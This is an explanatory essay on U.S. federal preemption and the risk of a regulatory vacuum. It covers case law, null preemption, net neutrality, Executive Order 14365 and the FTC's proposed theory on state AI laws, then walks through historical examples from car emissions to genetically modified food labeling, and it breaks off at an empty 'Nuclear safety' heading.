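# Federal preemption of state technology law and the risk of a regulatory vacuum

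## What are federal preemption and a regulatory vacuum?

In the United States, the federal government and the states both make law, often on the same subject. Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it even when state law conflicts with it. Most large industries operate under some preemptive federal statute. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, mentions drugs, banking, air travel, securities, car safety and tobacco.

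When Congress preempts state law, it usually replaces the state rules with a federal one. Many people include that replacement in the definition of preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes preemption in the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) as the idea that Congress should override state laws with national standards. But Congress can also remove state law without supplying a federal standard. This creates a regulatory vacuum, in which no federal rule applies and no state may make one. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Law Preemption Report* (2025) uses the phrase for what a proposed federal ban on state AI laws would have left behind.

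### How federal law displaces state law

States have a general power, called the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. They need no permission from Congress to use it. A state law therefore stands unless federal law displaces it. In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the Supreme Court restated that state law yields only to the Constitution or to a valid federal statute or treaty. The Court held that a lower court had been wrong to block a suit against a federal contractor when the government had neither ordered nor authorized the conduct at issue.

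Express preemption is preemption that Congress writes into a statute. In *Monsanto v. Durnell*, decided 7–2 on June 25, 2026, the Supreme Court applied the preemption clause in the federal pesticide law, which forbids states to impose labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. John Durnell had won a claim under Missouri law because the weedkiller Roundup carried no cancer warning, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved the label without one. Hjelmaas explains in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* that this approval was enough to bar the claim. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had put national uniformity ahead of consumer protection, according to News From The States.

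How much state law a federal statute displaces depends heavily on the phrase Congress picks. The airline law of 1978 bars state laws "related to" an airline's prices, routes or services, and the Supreme Court has read that phrase broadly enough to strike down state guidelines on how airlines advertise fares. The railroad safety law displaces state rules only once a federal rule is "covering" the same subject, which the Court treats as a narrower test. In a case about a crossing collision, described by Adkins and colleagues, the justices threw out the claim that the train was going too fast because federal speed limits dealt with speed. They let the claim about inadequate warning devices go ahead because the relevant federal rules did not deal with those. If Congress had written "related to", the second claim might well have failed too, even though no federal rule covered the point.

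Courts can also find preemption that Congress never stated. In field preemption, a court infers that federal law occupies a whole subject, either because federal regulation of it is so pervasive or because the federal interest in it is so dominant. The registration of foreign nationals is one such field. Federal law already made it an offense for them not to carry their registration papers. Arizona made the same conduct a state crime, and in 2012 the Supreme Court struck down the state law even though that law only reinforced the federal one.

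Conflict preemption applies when a state law clashes with a particular federal law. Sometimes it is impossible to comply with both. In the Court's example, if federal law banned the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could legally sell an avocado in that state, and the state law would fall. A state law can also conflict with a federal law's purpose. In 2000 the Court blocked a suit against Honda over a car with no driver's airbag because federal regulators had wanted carmakers to choose among several kinds of restraint so that airbags would be introduced gradually. Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have called for the Court to abandon this second kind of conflict preemption because, they say, judges end up enforcing purposes that Congress never enacted.

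The presumption against preemption holds that Congress did not mean to displace the states' police powers unless that was its "clear and manifest purpose". It is unclear how much this protects state law. The Supreme Court has called the presumption a cornerstone but has also decided several preemption cases without mentioning it. Since a 2016 decision, most federal appeals courts that have considered the question have held that the presumption no longer applies where a statute has an express preemption clause.

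### Floor, ceiling, state-only regulation and vacuum

Two questions sort the possible outcomes: has the federal government set a rule, and may the states set their own?

| | States may make their own rules | States may not |
|---|---|---|
| **Federal rule exists** | Floor | Ceiling |
| **No federal rule** | State-only regulation | Regulatory vacuum |

Suppose Congress requires companies that make electric heaters to report, within 30 days, any fire that injures someone, and lets states ask for more. This federal minimum is called a floor. California could require the report within ten days, or require reports of fires that hurt nobody, and a company selling there would have to comply with both federal and state rules. The federal law on electronic fund transfers also sets a floor. A state law that gives consumers greater protection does not count as inconsistent with it.

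Now suppose Congress keeps the 30-day duty but forbids states from adding to it. The federal rule is then a ceiling, as it is for pesticide labels. California can no longer impose its ten-day deadline or require reports of harmless fires. The company has only one form to fill in, and the government still learns of every injury within a month.

If Congress has neither passed its own law nor barred states from passing theirs, each state decides for itself. California might require a report within ten days, Ohio within sixty, and Texas might not require one at all. This is state-only regulation, and companies call the result a patchwork because they must follow several different rules at once. Texans would have no reporting law, but they could get one by persuading their legislature.

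The dormant Commerce Clause limits the states' freedom here. Under this doctrine, courts read the Constitution's grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress as also restricting the states, even where Congress has done nothing. California could not require reports only from out-of-state heater makers unless it had a valid reason unrelated to protecting its own firms, which is rare. Courts would uphold a rule that treated all makers alike unless its burden on interstate trade were clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. Congress can lift the restriction by authorizing the states to act.

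In the last cell, Congress bars states from requiring accident reports and doesn't require them itself, so no company has to report a fire to any government. If a heater model starts causing house fires in Sacramento, California's legislators can hold hearings and write to Washington, but they cannot order the manufacturer to report further fires.

Real statutes often fall into more than one cell, partly because of savings clauses, which list the state laws that a federal statute leaves standing. The federal trucking law bars state laws related to the prices, routes and services of trucking companies, but it has an exception for motor vehicle safety. In *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II*, decided unanimously on May 14, 2026, the Supreme Court held that this exception preserves claims that a freight broker, who matches shippers with trucking companies, negligently chose a trucking company.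 The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that brokers may now be liable for such negligence. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the trucking law would otherwise have barred the claim, as Steptoe & Johnson's *Is Congress the Next Stop for Freight Brokers* points out.

### Null preemption

The fullest account of the vacuum comes from Jonathan Remy Nash, a law professor at Emory University. In *Null Preemption*, Nash (2010) observed that judges and scholars assumed a federal standard would replace any state law that was preempted. He gave the name "null preemption" to cases where the federal government bars the states from regulating and sets a "zero level" of federal regulation.

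Congress can bar the states from regulating and leave the federal rule to an agency, which then writes none. Nash expected such combinations of congressional and agency action to be the most common. He was more willing to accept a vacuum when Congress openly bars state rules and decides against a federal one, and he thought it would be extremely rare for an agency to do both by itself.

Nash distinguishes a vacuum from a very low ceiling because even a trivial rule has effects. If heater makers only had to register with a federal office, that office would have a list of them and a reason to think about heaters, and registration duties often come before heavier ones. Filling in the forms would also cost the makers money. A company that wants no regulation should therefore prefer null preemption to a weak federal rule, while someone who wants regulation should prefer the weak rule.

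Deciding what counts as "no federal rule" is harder, because federal law regulates something about nearly every product. Nash proposes asking whether a particular risk remains unaddressed. By that test, a federal standard for heater cords, however detailed, would not fill a gap in accident reporting. The test is sensible, but companies and states will disagree about how finely to divide the risks.

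Nash sorts the ways a vacuum can arise into four types.

Intentional null preemption is a decision by Congress that neither the federal government nor the states should regulate a subject. Congress may want to leave the subject to market competition and bar the states from regulating it so that they cannot undo that choice. The familiar example is the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978. According to LawAI, a legal research group, Congress cut back federal control of fares and routes and stopped the states from regulating them instead.

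Regulatory-delay null preemption occurs when the ban on state rules takes effect before the federal rule is ready. For example, Congress might tell an agency to write the accident-reporting rule and bar state rules from the day the statute passes. No one would then have a duty to report accidents until the agency finished. Nash would accept this only if a worthwhile federal rule is coming within a reasonable time and having no rules in the meantime is better than having state rules, perhaps because state rules would burden people elsewhere. But outsiders can't easily tell whether an agency is working on a rule or has no intention of writing one. Nash calls the second case regulatory inaction and judges it more severely.

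A regulatory-preemptive mismatch, as Nash uses the term, occurs when Congress accidentally bars states from regulating something that the federal government doesn't regulate either. If federal law requires reports only of heater fires that injure people, but preempts any state law "related to" heater accidents, then states can't require a report of a fire that only destroyed a kitchen, and federal law doesn't require one. Officials or companies may later insist that Congress meant to leave the gap. Statutes seldom make clear whether it did, and Nash concedes that some of his examples, including the exemption of certain private securities sales from both federal and state safeguards, could be classified as either accidental or deliberate.

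In the last type, duplicative regulation, Congress preempts state law on the claim that it merely repeats federal law. For example, Congress might preempt state reporting duties because heater makers must already keep accident records for federal inspectors. This leaves no vacuum if keeping records serves the same purpose as reporting, but a state that thinks it doesn't will see a gap. Nash warns that sponsors may claim duplication to hide deregulation. He does not consider even true duplication a good enough reason to preempt, since a second set of officials may catch what the first misses.

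The four types are harder to tell apart in practice than in theory, because three of them depend on what legislators or officials intended, and a heater maker with no duty to report is in the same position under all four. They are still useful for working out what went wrong. For example, a deadline would help with delay but not with a ban that Congress drew too broadly.

Nash thought null preemption had been rare and guessed at the reasons. Large companies may care more about having one national rule than about having none, and a uniform rule may be easier to get from the federal government. Federal politicians may also find it unseemly to take away a state's power to protect its residents without giving them anything in return. He expected null preemption to become more common, mostly through agencies, which can blame Congress for the gap. This was his impression in 2010, based on a handful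 of examples rather than a count of statutes.

### Whether to regulate, and who decides

A regulatory vacuum and an ordinary lack of regulation can look the same on a given day, since the heater maker files no report in either case. They differ in who can change that. Where nobody has legislated, any state can act, and so can Congress. In a vacuum, the states must wait for the federal government to make a rule or lift its ban. Even if California lawmakers are the first to see new evidence of harm, it cannot lead to regulation until the federal government acts.

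Nash says that leaving a subject to the market may be the right policy. But he objects when the federal government decides not to regulate and also stops the states from deciding for themselves.

He explains the difference in terms of costs and benefits. If a rule's benefits, *B*, are less than its costs, *C*, Congress has good reason not to enact it. But barring states from enacting it also gives up the chance to watch one state try the rule, and a safeguard in case federal officials have misjudged the risk. If *F* is the value of both, a state's rule should survive when *B* + *F* is greater than *C*. Suppose a reporting duty prevents $8 million of harm and costs $10 million. It would be a bad federal law, but if *F* is worth $3 million, Congress should still leave a state free to adopt it.

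A state law can also do the country more harm than good. Suppose California's rule brings its residents $8 million in benefits and costs them $5 million, but also costs people in other states, who can't vote in California, $6 million. A legislature that considers only Californians would see a $3 million gain, although the country as a whole would lose $3 million. Nash accepts that preemption may be justified in such a case, even if no federal rule replaces the state's.

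Nash gives no method for measuring *F*, and he assumes that a federal system is valuable. Readers who doubt that states learn much from one another will set *F* near zero, which makes the case against a vacuum much weaker for them. Nash thought the two governments more often disagree about the size of the risk, or about how much proof to require before acting. He also thought the federal government's confidence in its own estimate is rarely a good enough reason to stop a state from acting on a different one.

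## Can states be blocked where no federal rule exists?

Congress often leaves a subject unregulated without saying whether the states may regulate it, and an agency with power over a subject sometimes chooses not to use it. Companies that object to a state law may then argue that this inaction was a federal decision that binds the states. The Supreme Court has accepted this argument in some cases and rejected it in others, depending mainly on why the federal government did not act.

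### When doing nothing counts as a decision

The argument has had the most success in labor law. In the 1940s, foremen at Bethlehem Steel wanted a union. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that oversees unions in private companies, had power over the steel industry but was then refusing to recognize unions of supervisors. The foremen turned to New York's labor board, which was willing to help. In *Bethlehem Steel v. New York State Labor Relations Board* (1947), the Supreme Court held that New York could not act. Justice Robert Jackson accepted that states may regulate a subject that a federal agency has yet to address. But he wrote that a refusal to use federal power can take on "the character of a ruling that no such regulation is appropriate", and he considered the NLRB's treatment of foremen to be such a refusal. Ten years later, in *Guss v. Utah*, the Court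 even barred a state board from hearing a dispute that the NLRB had declined because the business was too local.

In *Machinists v. Wisconsin Employment Relations Commission* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Wisconsin could not stop union members at a machine-tool company from refusing overtime during contract talks. The company had complained to the NLRB, where an official found that federal law did not prohibit the refusal. Wisconsin's commission then ordered the union to stop. Federal law bans some of the tactics that unions and employers use against each other, and the Court concluded that Congress had meant to leave others to "the free play of economic forces". A state that banned a tactic Congress had deliberately allowed could upset the balance Congress had set between the two sides.

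Outside labor law, the argument has usually failed. In 1967 the Federal Power Commission decided that it had no jurisdiction over certain rural electric cooperatives. When Arkansas began to regulate one cooperative's wholesale rates, the cooperative argued that the federal decision had freed it from rate regulation altogether. In *Arkansas Electric Cooperative v. Arkansas Public Service Commission* (1983), the Court agreed that a federal choice to leave an area unregulated can have "as much pre-emptive force as a decision to regulate". But the commission had concluded only that the cooperatives were outside its authority, not that they should go unregulated.

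Five years later, in *Puerto Rico v. Isla Petroleum* (1988), the Court considered whether Puerto Rico could limit oil companies' profit margins on gasoline. Federal controls on oil prices had expired in 1981, and the companies argued that Congress had thereby chosen a free market, which Puerto Rico could not disturb. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that preemption must be based on a text. Congress had let one law lapse without replacing it, so no federal law displaced Puerto Rico's.

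*Freightliner v. Myrick* (1995) arose from crashes involving trucks without antilock brakes. Federal regulators had set stopping distances for trucks, but a federal appeals court threw out that standard in 1978 for lack of sufficient evidence. The manufacturers argued that the absence of a federal standard protected them from lawsuits under state law. All nine justices ruled against them because regulators had never decided to exempt trucks from state braking rules, and no federal standard existed for the manufacturers to violate by following state law.

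In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court unanimously let a state-law suit proceed against the maker of a boat motor sold without a propeller guard. The propeller had killed Jeanne Sprietsma, and her husband sued. The Coast Guard had considered requiring guards but decided in 1990 that the data did not support a national requirement. An agency can find the evidence too weak for a federal rule and still leave the matter to the states, and the federal government told the justices that the Coast Guard had not meant to block state law.

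Federal inaction displaces state law only if Congress, or an agency acting within powers that Congress gave it, has decided that no one should regulate the subject. Suppose a federal safety agency plans to make heater companies report fires, then drops the plan because it lacks the staff or the evidence. California can still require the reports. Its position would be much weaker if Congress had told the agency to decide whether companies should have to report fires at all, and the agency had decided that they should not.

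The test is hard to apply because agencies often give several reasons for dropping a rule, and a later administration may describe the same decision differently. Congress's reasons for not passing a law are even harder to establish, since members vote against a bill for different reasons. The Court has sometimes declined to infer much from even a clear omission. Nash cites *Goldstein v. California* (1973), in which the Court let California punish the copying of sound recordings that Congress had left without copyright protection.

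In *Nothing is Real* (2007), Robert Glicksman proposed stricter limits on courts. Where there is no federal regulation, courts could never infer that federal law occupies a whole field merely because a state's policy conflicts with a federal one. They could infer this only if Congress had explicitly given an agency the power to preempt state law to keep states from subverting federal goals, and the agency had used that power clearly and persuasively. They could never infer it if the agency had no jurisdiction over the activity, and they should not defer to an agency's view of how much state law its statute displaces.

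*Arkansas Electric* fits these recommendations well. *Bethlehem Steel* doesn't, because the NLRB had no explicit power to preempt. Under Glicksman's approach, judges would seldom have to guess what federal silence meant. But they would sometimes let a state undo a choice that Congress had made but not written down, as the majority in *Machinists* thought Wisconsin was doing. That drawback seems modest, since Congress can always write its choice into law.

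### What Congress has to write

An express ban on state rules can apply even when there is no federal rule. The Clean Air Act forbids states from setting emission standards for new cars unless the EPA grants a waiver. Under President George W. Bush, the EPA maintained that it had no authority to limit greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court held in 2007 that it did. The agency then refused the waiver that California needed to impose its own limits, and two years after the decision there was still no federal limit. Nash made this episode his main case study of null preemption.

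The Constitution restricts how Congress may write such a ban. Congress can regulate people and companies, but it cannot order state legislatures to pass laws or not to pass them. A 1992 federal law barred states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey repealed part of its gambling ban so that casinos and racetracks could take bets, and the sports leagues sued. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down the federal law. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a valid preemption provision must rest on one of Congress's constitutional powers and must be best read as one that "regulates private actors".

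A federal law worded as an order to the states can still be valid. Congress worded the airline deregulation law of 1978 that way, but Alito treated it as valid because it gave airlines a federal right to do business "subject only to certain (federal) constraints". The betting law gave nobody a comparable right, because it stopped states from permitting an activity rather than from restricting one. Casinos in New Jersey gained no freedom when the law barred the state from legalizing sports betting.

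*Murphy* can be read in two ways on whether Congress may ban state AI laws without regulating AI itself. On the strong reading, the words "federal constraints" mean that Congress must supply some scheme of its own, and a bare ban would be an unconstitutional command to state legislatures. On the weaker reading, a federal right to be free of state regulation is enough.

The weaker reading is more likely to prevail. The airline law was deregulatory, so the right it gave airlines was largely a right to be left alone. In *Machinists*, the Court also protected conduct that Congress had chosen not to regulate. A ban on state restrictions would free AI developers from duties they would otherwise owe, so it resembles the airline law more than the betting law. Supporters of the stronger reading can fairly reply that airlines remained under federal safety rules and a federal ban on deceptive practices,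 while AI developers might face no federal statute written for them. In *Murphy*, the Court did not have to choose between the readings because the betting provision failed under either.

If the weaker reading is right, *Murphy* gives states little protection against a regulatory vacuum. Congress could satisfy the decision without writing any safety rules, by enacting a sentence that says developers may build and sell AI models free of state requirements.

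### How the FCC tried to keep states out of net neutrality

Agencies have a harder time than Congress blocking state laws where no federal rule exists, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) found with net neutrality. Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should carry all lawful traffic without blocking it, slowing it down or charging websites for priority. The FCC's power to require it depends on how the law classifies broadband. If broadband is a "telecommunications service", the FCC can regulate providers as common carriers, much as it regulates telephone companies. If it is an "information service", the FCC has far less power over them.

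In 2015 the FCC classified broadband as a telecommunications service and adopted net neutrality rules. In December 2017, after a change of president, a new majority of commissioners voted 3–2 to reverse the classification and repeal the rules. The FCC still required providers to disclose how they manage traffic, but it barred states from imposing any requirement it had just repealed or any stricter than its new approach. That would have left only general laws on competition and deception to stop providers from blocking or slowing traffic.

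California passed its own net neutrality law anyway. Governor Jerry Brown signed it on September 30, 2018, and the Justice Department sued the same day. California agreed not to enforce the law while courts considered a challenge to the FCC's order.

In October 2019, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld most of the repeal in *Mozilla v. FCC* but struck down the blanket bar on state rules by two votes to one. By classifying broadband as an information service, the FCC had moved it outside the part of the statute that would have let the agency impose net neutrality. The majority found no other provision that let the agency stop states from imposing it. Judge Stephen Williams dissented on this point, arguing that the power to choose a deregulated system had to include the power to protect that system from fifty state legislatures. The majority left open the possibility that a particular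 state law might conflict with the FCC's order.

Broadband companies then tried to show that California's net neutrality law conflicted with federal policy. The Justice Department had dropped its own suit after President Joe Biden took office, but the companies continued theirs. In January 2022 the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, refused to block the law. The companies failed for much the same reason the FCC had. The agency could not turn its lack of regulatory authority into a federal policy that bound the states. The companies dropped the case a few months later.

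In April 2024, the FCC voted to reclassify broadband again and restore the federal net neutrality rules. The Sixth Circuit suspended the new rules that summer and struck them down on January 2, 2025, holding that broadband is an information service under the Communications Act. California's law remained in force, so the FCC's 2017 attempt to create a regulatory vacuum resulted in regulation by states alone.

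The Eighth Circuit ruled differently in 2018, when it stopped Minnesota from regulating an internet telephone service on the ground that the FCC's policy was to leave information services unregulated. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, but Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, doubted that a federal policy of not regulating counts as "law" under the Supremacy Clause. In 2024, the Second Circuit upheld a New York law that requires internet providers to offer cheap plans to poor households.

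The FCC might have done better to keep its authority over broadband and formally decline to use it, as *Arkansas Electric* suggests. Its position in 2017 was awkward because it wanted to disclaim the power to regulate while keeping the power to preempt state law.

### What Executive Order 14365 can do

Congress considered banning state AI laws in 2025 but did not. On December 11 of that year, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed several federal agencies to act against those laws. The order could not itself repeal or suspend any state law, because an executive order alone is not among the sources of preemption that the Supreme Court listed in *Hencely*.

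An executive order can displace state law when the president is using a power that Congress has granted. In 1974, the Supreme Court relied on an executive order about labor relations in the federal workforce to protect a union from libel judgments under Virginia law. The order could have that effect because statutes gave the president authority over federal employees. Congress has passed no comparable statute giving the president authority over private AI developers. Trump could still direct federal officials to use the powers they already had.

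Trump told the attorney general to set up a team of lawyers, the AI Litigation Task Force, that would work only on contesting the states' AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order gives the task force no new legal grounds. The task force must persuade a judge that a state law violates the Constitution, for example by burdening interstate commerce or free speech, or conflicts with an existing federal statute. The Justice Department joined a court fight over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote the law before any court had ruled.

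Trump also ordered that states with "onerous" AI laws be ineligible for part of a federal broadband program, the funds left over for purposes other than building networks. Such a condition leaves the state law in force but makes it more expensive to keep. A state could sue, since an agency needs authority from Congress to attach a condition to a grant, but a state that badly wants the money may prefer to change its law.

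Trump also told the FCC to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Such a standard would at least replace the state rules with a federal one. But after *Mozilla*, the FCC would have to find a statute that gives it power over companies that train AI models, and its powers mostly concern communications by wire and radio.

State legislatures have not treated the order as binding. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after the president warned them not to.

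### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The instruction to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has the most developed legal theory behind it. Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Trump ordered the commission to explain when this prohibition preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed answer (FTC, 2026).

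The FTC contends that AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give the most accurate and useful output they can. In its view, a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal therefore deceives its customers, though ordinary errors caused by the limits of the technology do not count. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the commission applies this reasoning to state laws that make developers liable for discriminatory results, because developers may alter their models' outputs to reduce the risk and not disclose it. The FTC says that wanting to comply with state law would be no defense. It concedes that the FTC Act does not expressly preempt state law, but argues that a state law requiring deception conflicts with Section 5 and must yield.

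The FTC's main example is Colorado's law. The original version required AI companies to guard against outputs that could lead to discrimination, including when customers used them in foreseeable ways. The FTC says the revised version raises similar concerns because a company might still be liable for what its customers do.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, urged the commission to withdraw the proposal. EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) argue that the Constitution gives lawmaking power to Congress, which has declined to block state AI laws, and that an agency cannot get around this with a policy statement. EPIC also denies that obeying a state consumer protection law deceives anyone, and thinks a company that ignored such a law would be more likely to violate Section 5.

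EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot preempt state law. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2026), writing with 20 other attorneys general, cites the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC*, which held that an agency has no power to preempt unless Congress confers it. But the FTC can still argue that Section 5, an act of Congress, preempts state law and that the commission is only pointing out the conflict. Congress's failure to pass a moratorium doesn't help EPIC much either, since it is weak evidence of what an older statute means. The FTC's theory depends on whether state law actually conflicts with Section 5.

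It is hard to find a conflict between Colorado's law and federal law. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users clearly what its model is designed to do. A developer could therefore adjust its model to comply with Colorado's law, disclose the change, and satisfy both. Compliance would still be possible, though inconvenient, because the disclosure would have to be prominent and the FTC has warned against burying it in terms of service.

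The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) reached a similar conclusion, even though it favors a national framework and worries about excessive state regulation. It knew of no state AI law that made it impossible for a company to comply with both that law and Section 5. It contrasted the FTC's theory with *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), in which federal law prevented generic drug makers from changing their labels as state law required. The FTC relied on a 1988 decision about natural gas, which Congress had placed under comprehensive federal control. Consumer protection has no history of such control, and states have enforced their own deception laws alongside the FTC for decades.

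The FTC could instead argue that state laws obstruct the purpose of Section 5. In Arnold & Porter's version of the argument, a law like Colorado's may push developers to change outputs in ways that are hard to disclose fully, which makes deception more likely. This is the FTC's better argument, but it depends on a prediction about how companies will behave. Judges would also have to infer a great deal from a general purpose, a method that Thomas and Gorsuch reject. The argument would also fail under Glicksman's recommendations, because Congress has not explicitly authorized the FTC to preempt state AI laws and courts would give no weight to the agency's own view of preemption.

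The FTC would have a stronger legal basis for preempting state AI laws if it issued a formal rule. Jung (2026), in *The FTC's AI Preemption Authority is Limited*, argues that the agency would have to issue one, following both the ordinary procedures for federal agencies and a more demanding set for its own consumer protection rules. It would still need to show that a state law conflicted with the rule.

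Even if the FTC won completely, many state AI laws would remain in force. Its theory covers laws that lead companies to alter what their models tell users. Requiring a company to publish a safety plan or report an accident doesn't change what its models tell users, so the FTC has no obvious way to challenge such a requirement under this theory.

The proposal was not binding when the FTC published it. After comments closed, PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem* noted that the agency had set no date for a final version. On November 29, 2026, Broadband Breakfast still described it as a proposed statement and listed a court ruling on the theory among the things to watch for. EPIC's more immediate worry is that companies will stop following state laws because they fear an FTC investigation. Doing so would be a considerable risk, because the state could still enforce its law and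 a judge might well reject the FTC's theory.

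## How has Congress usually preempted state technology law?

Unlike the FCC in *Mozilla*, Congress can preempt state law on any subject within its constitutional powers, and it has done so hundreds of times. In the best-known technology examples, it also wrote a federal rule, although that rule was sometimes weaker than the state laws it displaced and sometimes came years after the preemption.

### How often Congress preempts

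The U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations, in *Federal Statutory Preemption of State and Local Authority* (1992), counted about 439 significant preemption statutes since 1789, more than half of them enacted since 1969. The National Academy of Public Administration, in *Beyond Preemption* (2006), put the total at 520 by 2004. By its count, Congress passed 29 preemption statutes before 1900, 47 in the 1960s, 102 in the 1970s, 93 in the 1980s and 83 in the 1990s. Zimmerman's later book, *Innovative Congressional Minimum Standards Preemption Statutes*, gives a total of more than 700.

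These are counts of statutes, so a law that displaced one state rule counts the same as a law that displaced hundreds. The 1992 inventory also combined laws that set floors, laws that set ceilings and laws that ordered states to act. It left out preemption that judges had inferred or agencies had imposed. The totals show that preemption became much more common after the 1960s, but they do not show how often Congress left a subject without any rule.

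### Why Congress preempts

In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025) examined how Congress divided authority over earlier technologies and found three main purposes for preempting state law. The most common was to prevent a patchwork of state rules in industries that sell the same product nationwide. Congress has also preempted state law to keep an outlier state from setting the standard for the whole country, and to make use of federal expertise, as in medicine, where the Food and Drug Administration employs thousands of scientists.

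Fu and Phillips-Robins think that differences between state laws justify preemption only if the savings from a single rule outweigh the benefits of letting each state fit its laws to its own conditions. They also think that one state going further than the rest does not justify preemption unless its rule is badly designed and likely to spread.

State officials surveyed by the U.S. Advisory Commission on Intergovernmental Relations in the late 1980s reported that federal preemption seldom solved problems that had started in other states and more often kept them from adopting policies they preferred. The officials had an obvious interest in criticizing preemption, but most also accepted that some of it was necessary.

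### Cars and nutrition labels

California issued the country's first limits on car emissions in the early 1960s because of smog in Los Angeles. Carmakers opposed the limits, then argued that California was a special case and other states did not need to copy it. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, carmakers began asking for national standards only when New York, Pennsylvania and other states considered their own limits.

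In 1965 Congress authorized the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare to set emission standards for new cars. The National Research Council, in *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), traces this decision mainly to the testimony of a department official, who told senators that "you would go out of your mind" trying to design engines for a different standard in each state. Congress did not expressly forbid state standards until 1967, after manufacturers argued that the industry needed a single standard.

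California's members of Congress won an exception because the state had unusually bad smog and had started regulating first. California could seek a federal waiver to set stricter emissions standards for cars. Congress reasoned that carmakers could cope with one variation from the national standards, and some members wanted California to keep testing new controls for the rest of the country.

At first, the federal emission standards matched California's. For 1968 models, they limited hydrocarbons to 275 parts per million of exhaust and carbon monoxide to 1.5%, according to the Congressional Record. California had set the same limits for 1966 models. Most other states had no limits, so their residents gained protection from the federal standards.

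But those states could no longer go further if the federal standards proved too weak. In his 1970 article *Motor Vehicle Air Pollution*, the law professor David Currie called for Congress to repeal the ban because it severely restricted what states could do about an urgent problem. By 1977 many states were struggling to meet federal clean-air deadlines, and a House committee concluded that the ban was hindering them. Congress kept the ban but let those states adopt California's standards if they gave carmakers at least two years' notice and copied the standards exactly, so carmakers would still have to build only two versions of a car.

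Food companies went to Congress for a similar reason. In the late 1980s, many states were considering bills on food labels, and manufacturers feared having to meet many different requirements. President George H.W. Bush's administration at first doubted that preemption was necessary, while state leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and unenforced. Fu and Phillips-Robins explain that Congress won support by writing tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

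The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 made nutrition information, until then largely voluntary, compulsory on most packaged foods. The act displaced state nutrition labels that differed from the federal one but left states free to require safety warnings. States could not set stricter nutrition labeling rules, but the federal requirements were fairly demanding. Congress also avoided a gap in regulation by delaying the ban on different state nutrition labels until the federal regulations took effect.

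### Email and genetically modified food

By 2003, more than 30 states had laws on unsolicited commercial email, or spam. That September, California enacted one of the strictest. It barred companies from emailing advertisements to people who had neither agreed to receive them nor done business with the sender, and it let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. The law was due to take effect on January 1, 2004. President George W. Bush signed the federal CAN-SPAM Act on December 16, 2003, and it took effect on the day California's law would have.

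CAN-SPAM displaced state laws that specifically regulated commercial email, except for provisions against falsity or deception. It bans misleading subject lines and requires companies to stop emailing people who opt out. However, a company may send the first message without permission, and ordinary recipients cannot sue. The act was therefore weaker than California's law, although it gave some protection to people in states that had no spam law.

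The evidence on spam after the act is discouraging. The FTC told Congress in December 2005 that the volume of spam had begun to level off and that better filters were keeping more of it out of inboxes. But the criminologist Alex Kigerl, in *CAN SPAM Act: An Empirical Analysis* (2009), examined about two million spam messages from 1998 to 2008 and found that the act had no observable effect on the amount of spam. In 2010 the security company Symantec classed about 89% of all email as spam.

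This does not show that California's law would have worked better. Many spammers hid their identities and already ignored laws against deception, so they would probably have ignored a consent rule too. Congress displaced California's rule before it took effect, so nobody could compare the two approaches. The rule would probably have had more effect on advertising from legitimate companies, which usually obey the law and would have needed recipients' permission.

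Vermont's labeling law for genetically modified (GM) food was in effect for less than a month before Congress preempted it. Vermont passed the law in 2014. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws that would apply only if enough other states joined them, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending. Vermont's requirement began on July 1, 2016. On July 29, President Barack Obama signed a law that barred state labeling rules for GM food and required the Department of Agriculture to write national ones.

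Fu and Phillips-Robins consider this the clearest example of Congress restraining an outlier state. They add that food companies worried less about Vermont alone than about what its law required and the chance that other states would copy it. The case therefore closely resembles the earlier ones, in which companies feared a patchwork of state laws.

They describe the federal standard as "far weaker" than Vermont's. A company can disclose GM ingredients through a code that shoppers scan with a phone, instead of in words on the package. The ban on state labels applied immediately, but the department did not require companies to follow the federal rule until January 1, 2022, so for more than five years no company had to label GM food. Nash calls this regulatory-delay null preemption. The delay probably did little harm to health, since experts broadly agreed that GM foods posed no additional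 risk. But shoppers who wanted the information for other reasons had to rely on companies to volunteer it.

### Nuclear safety

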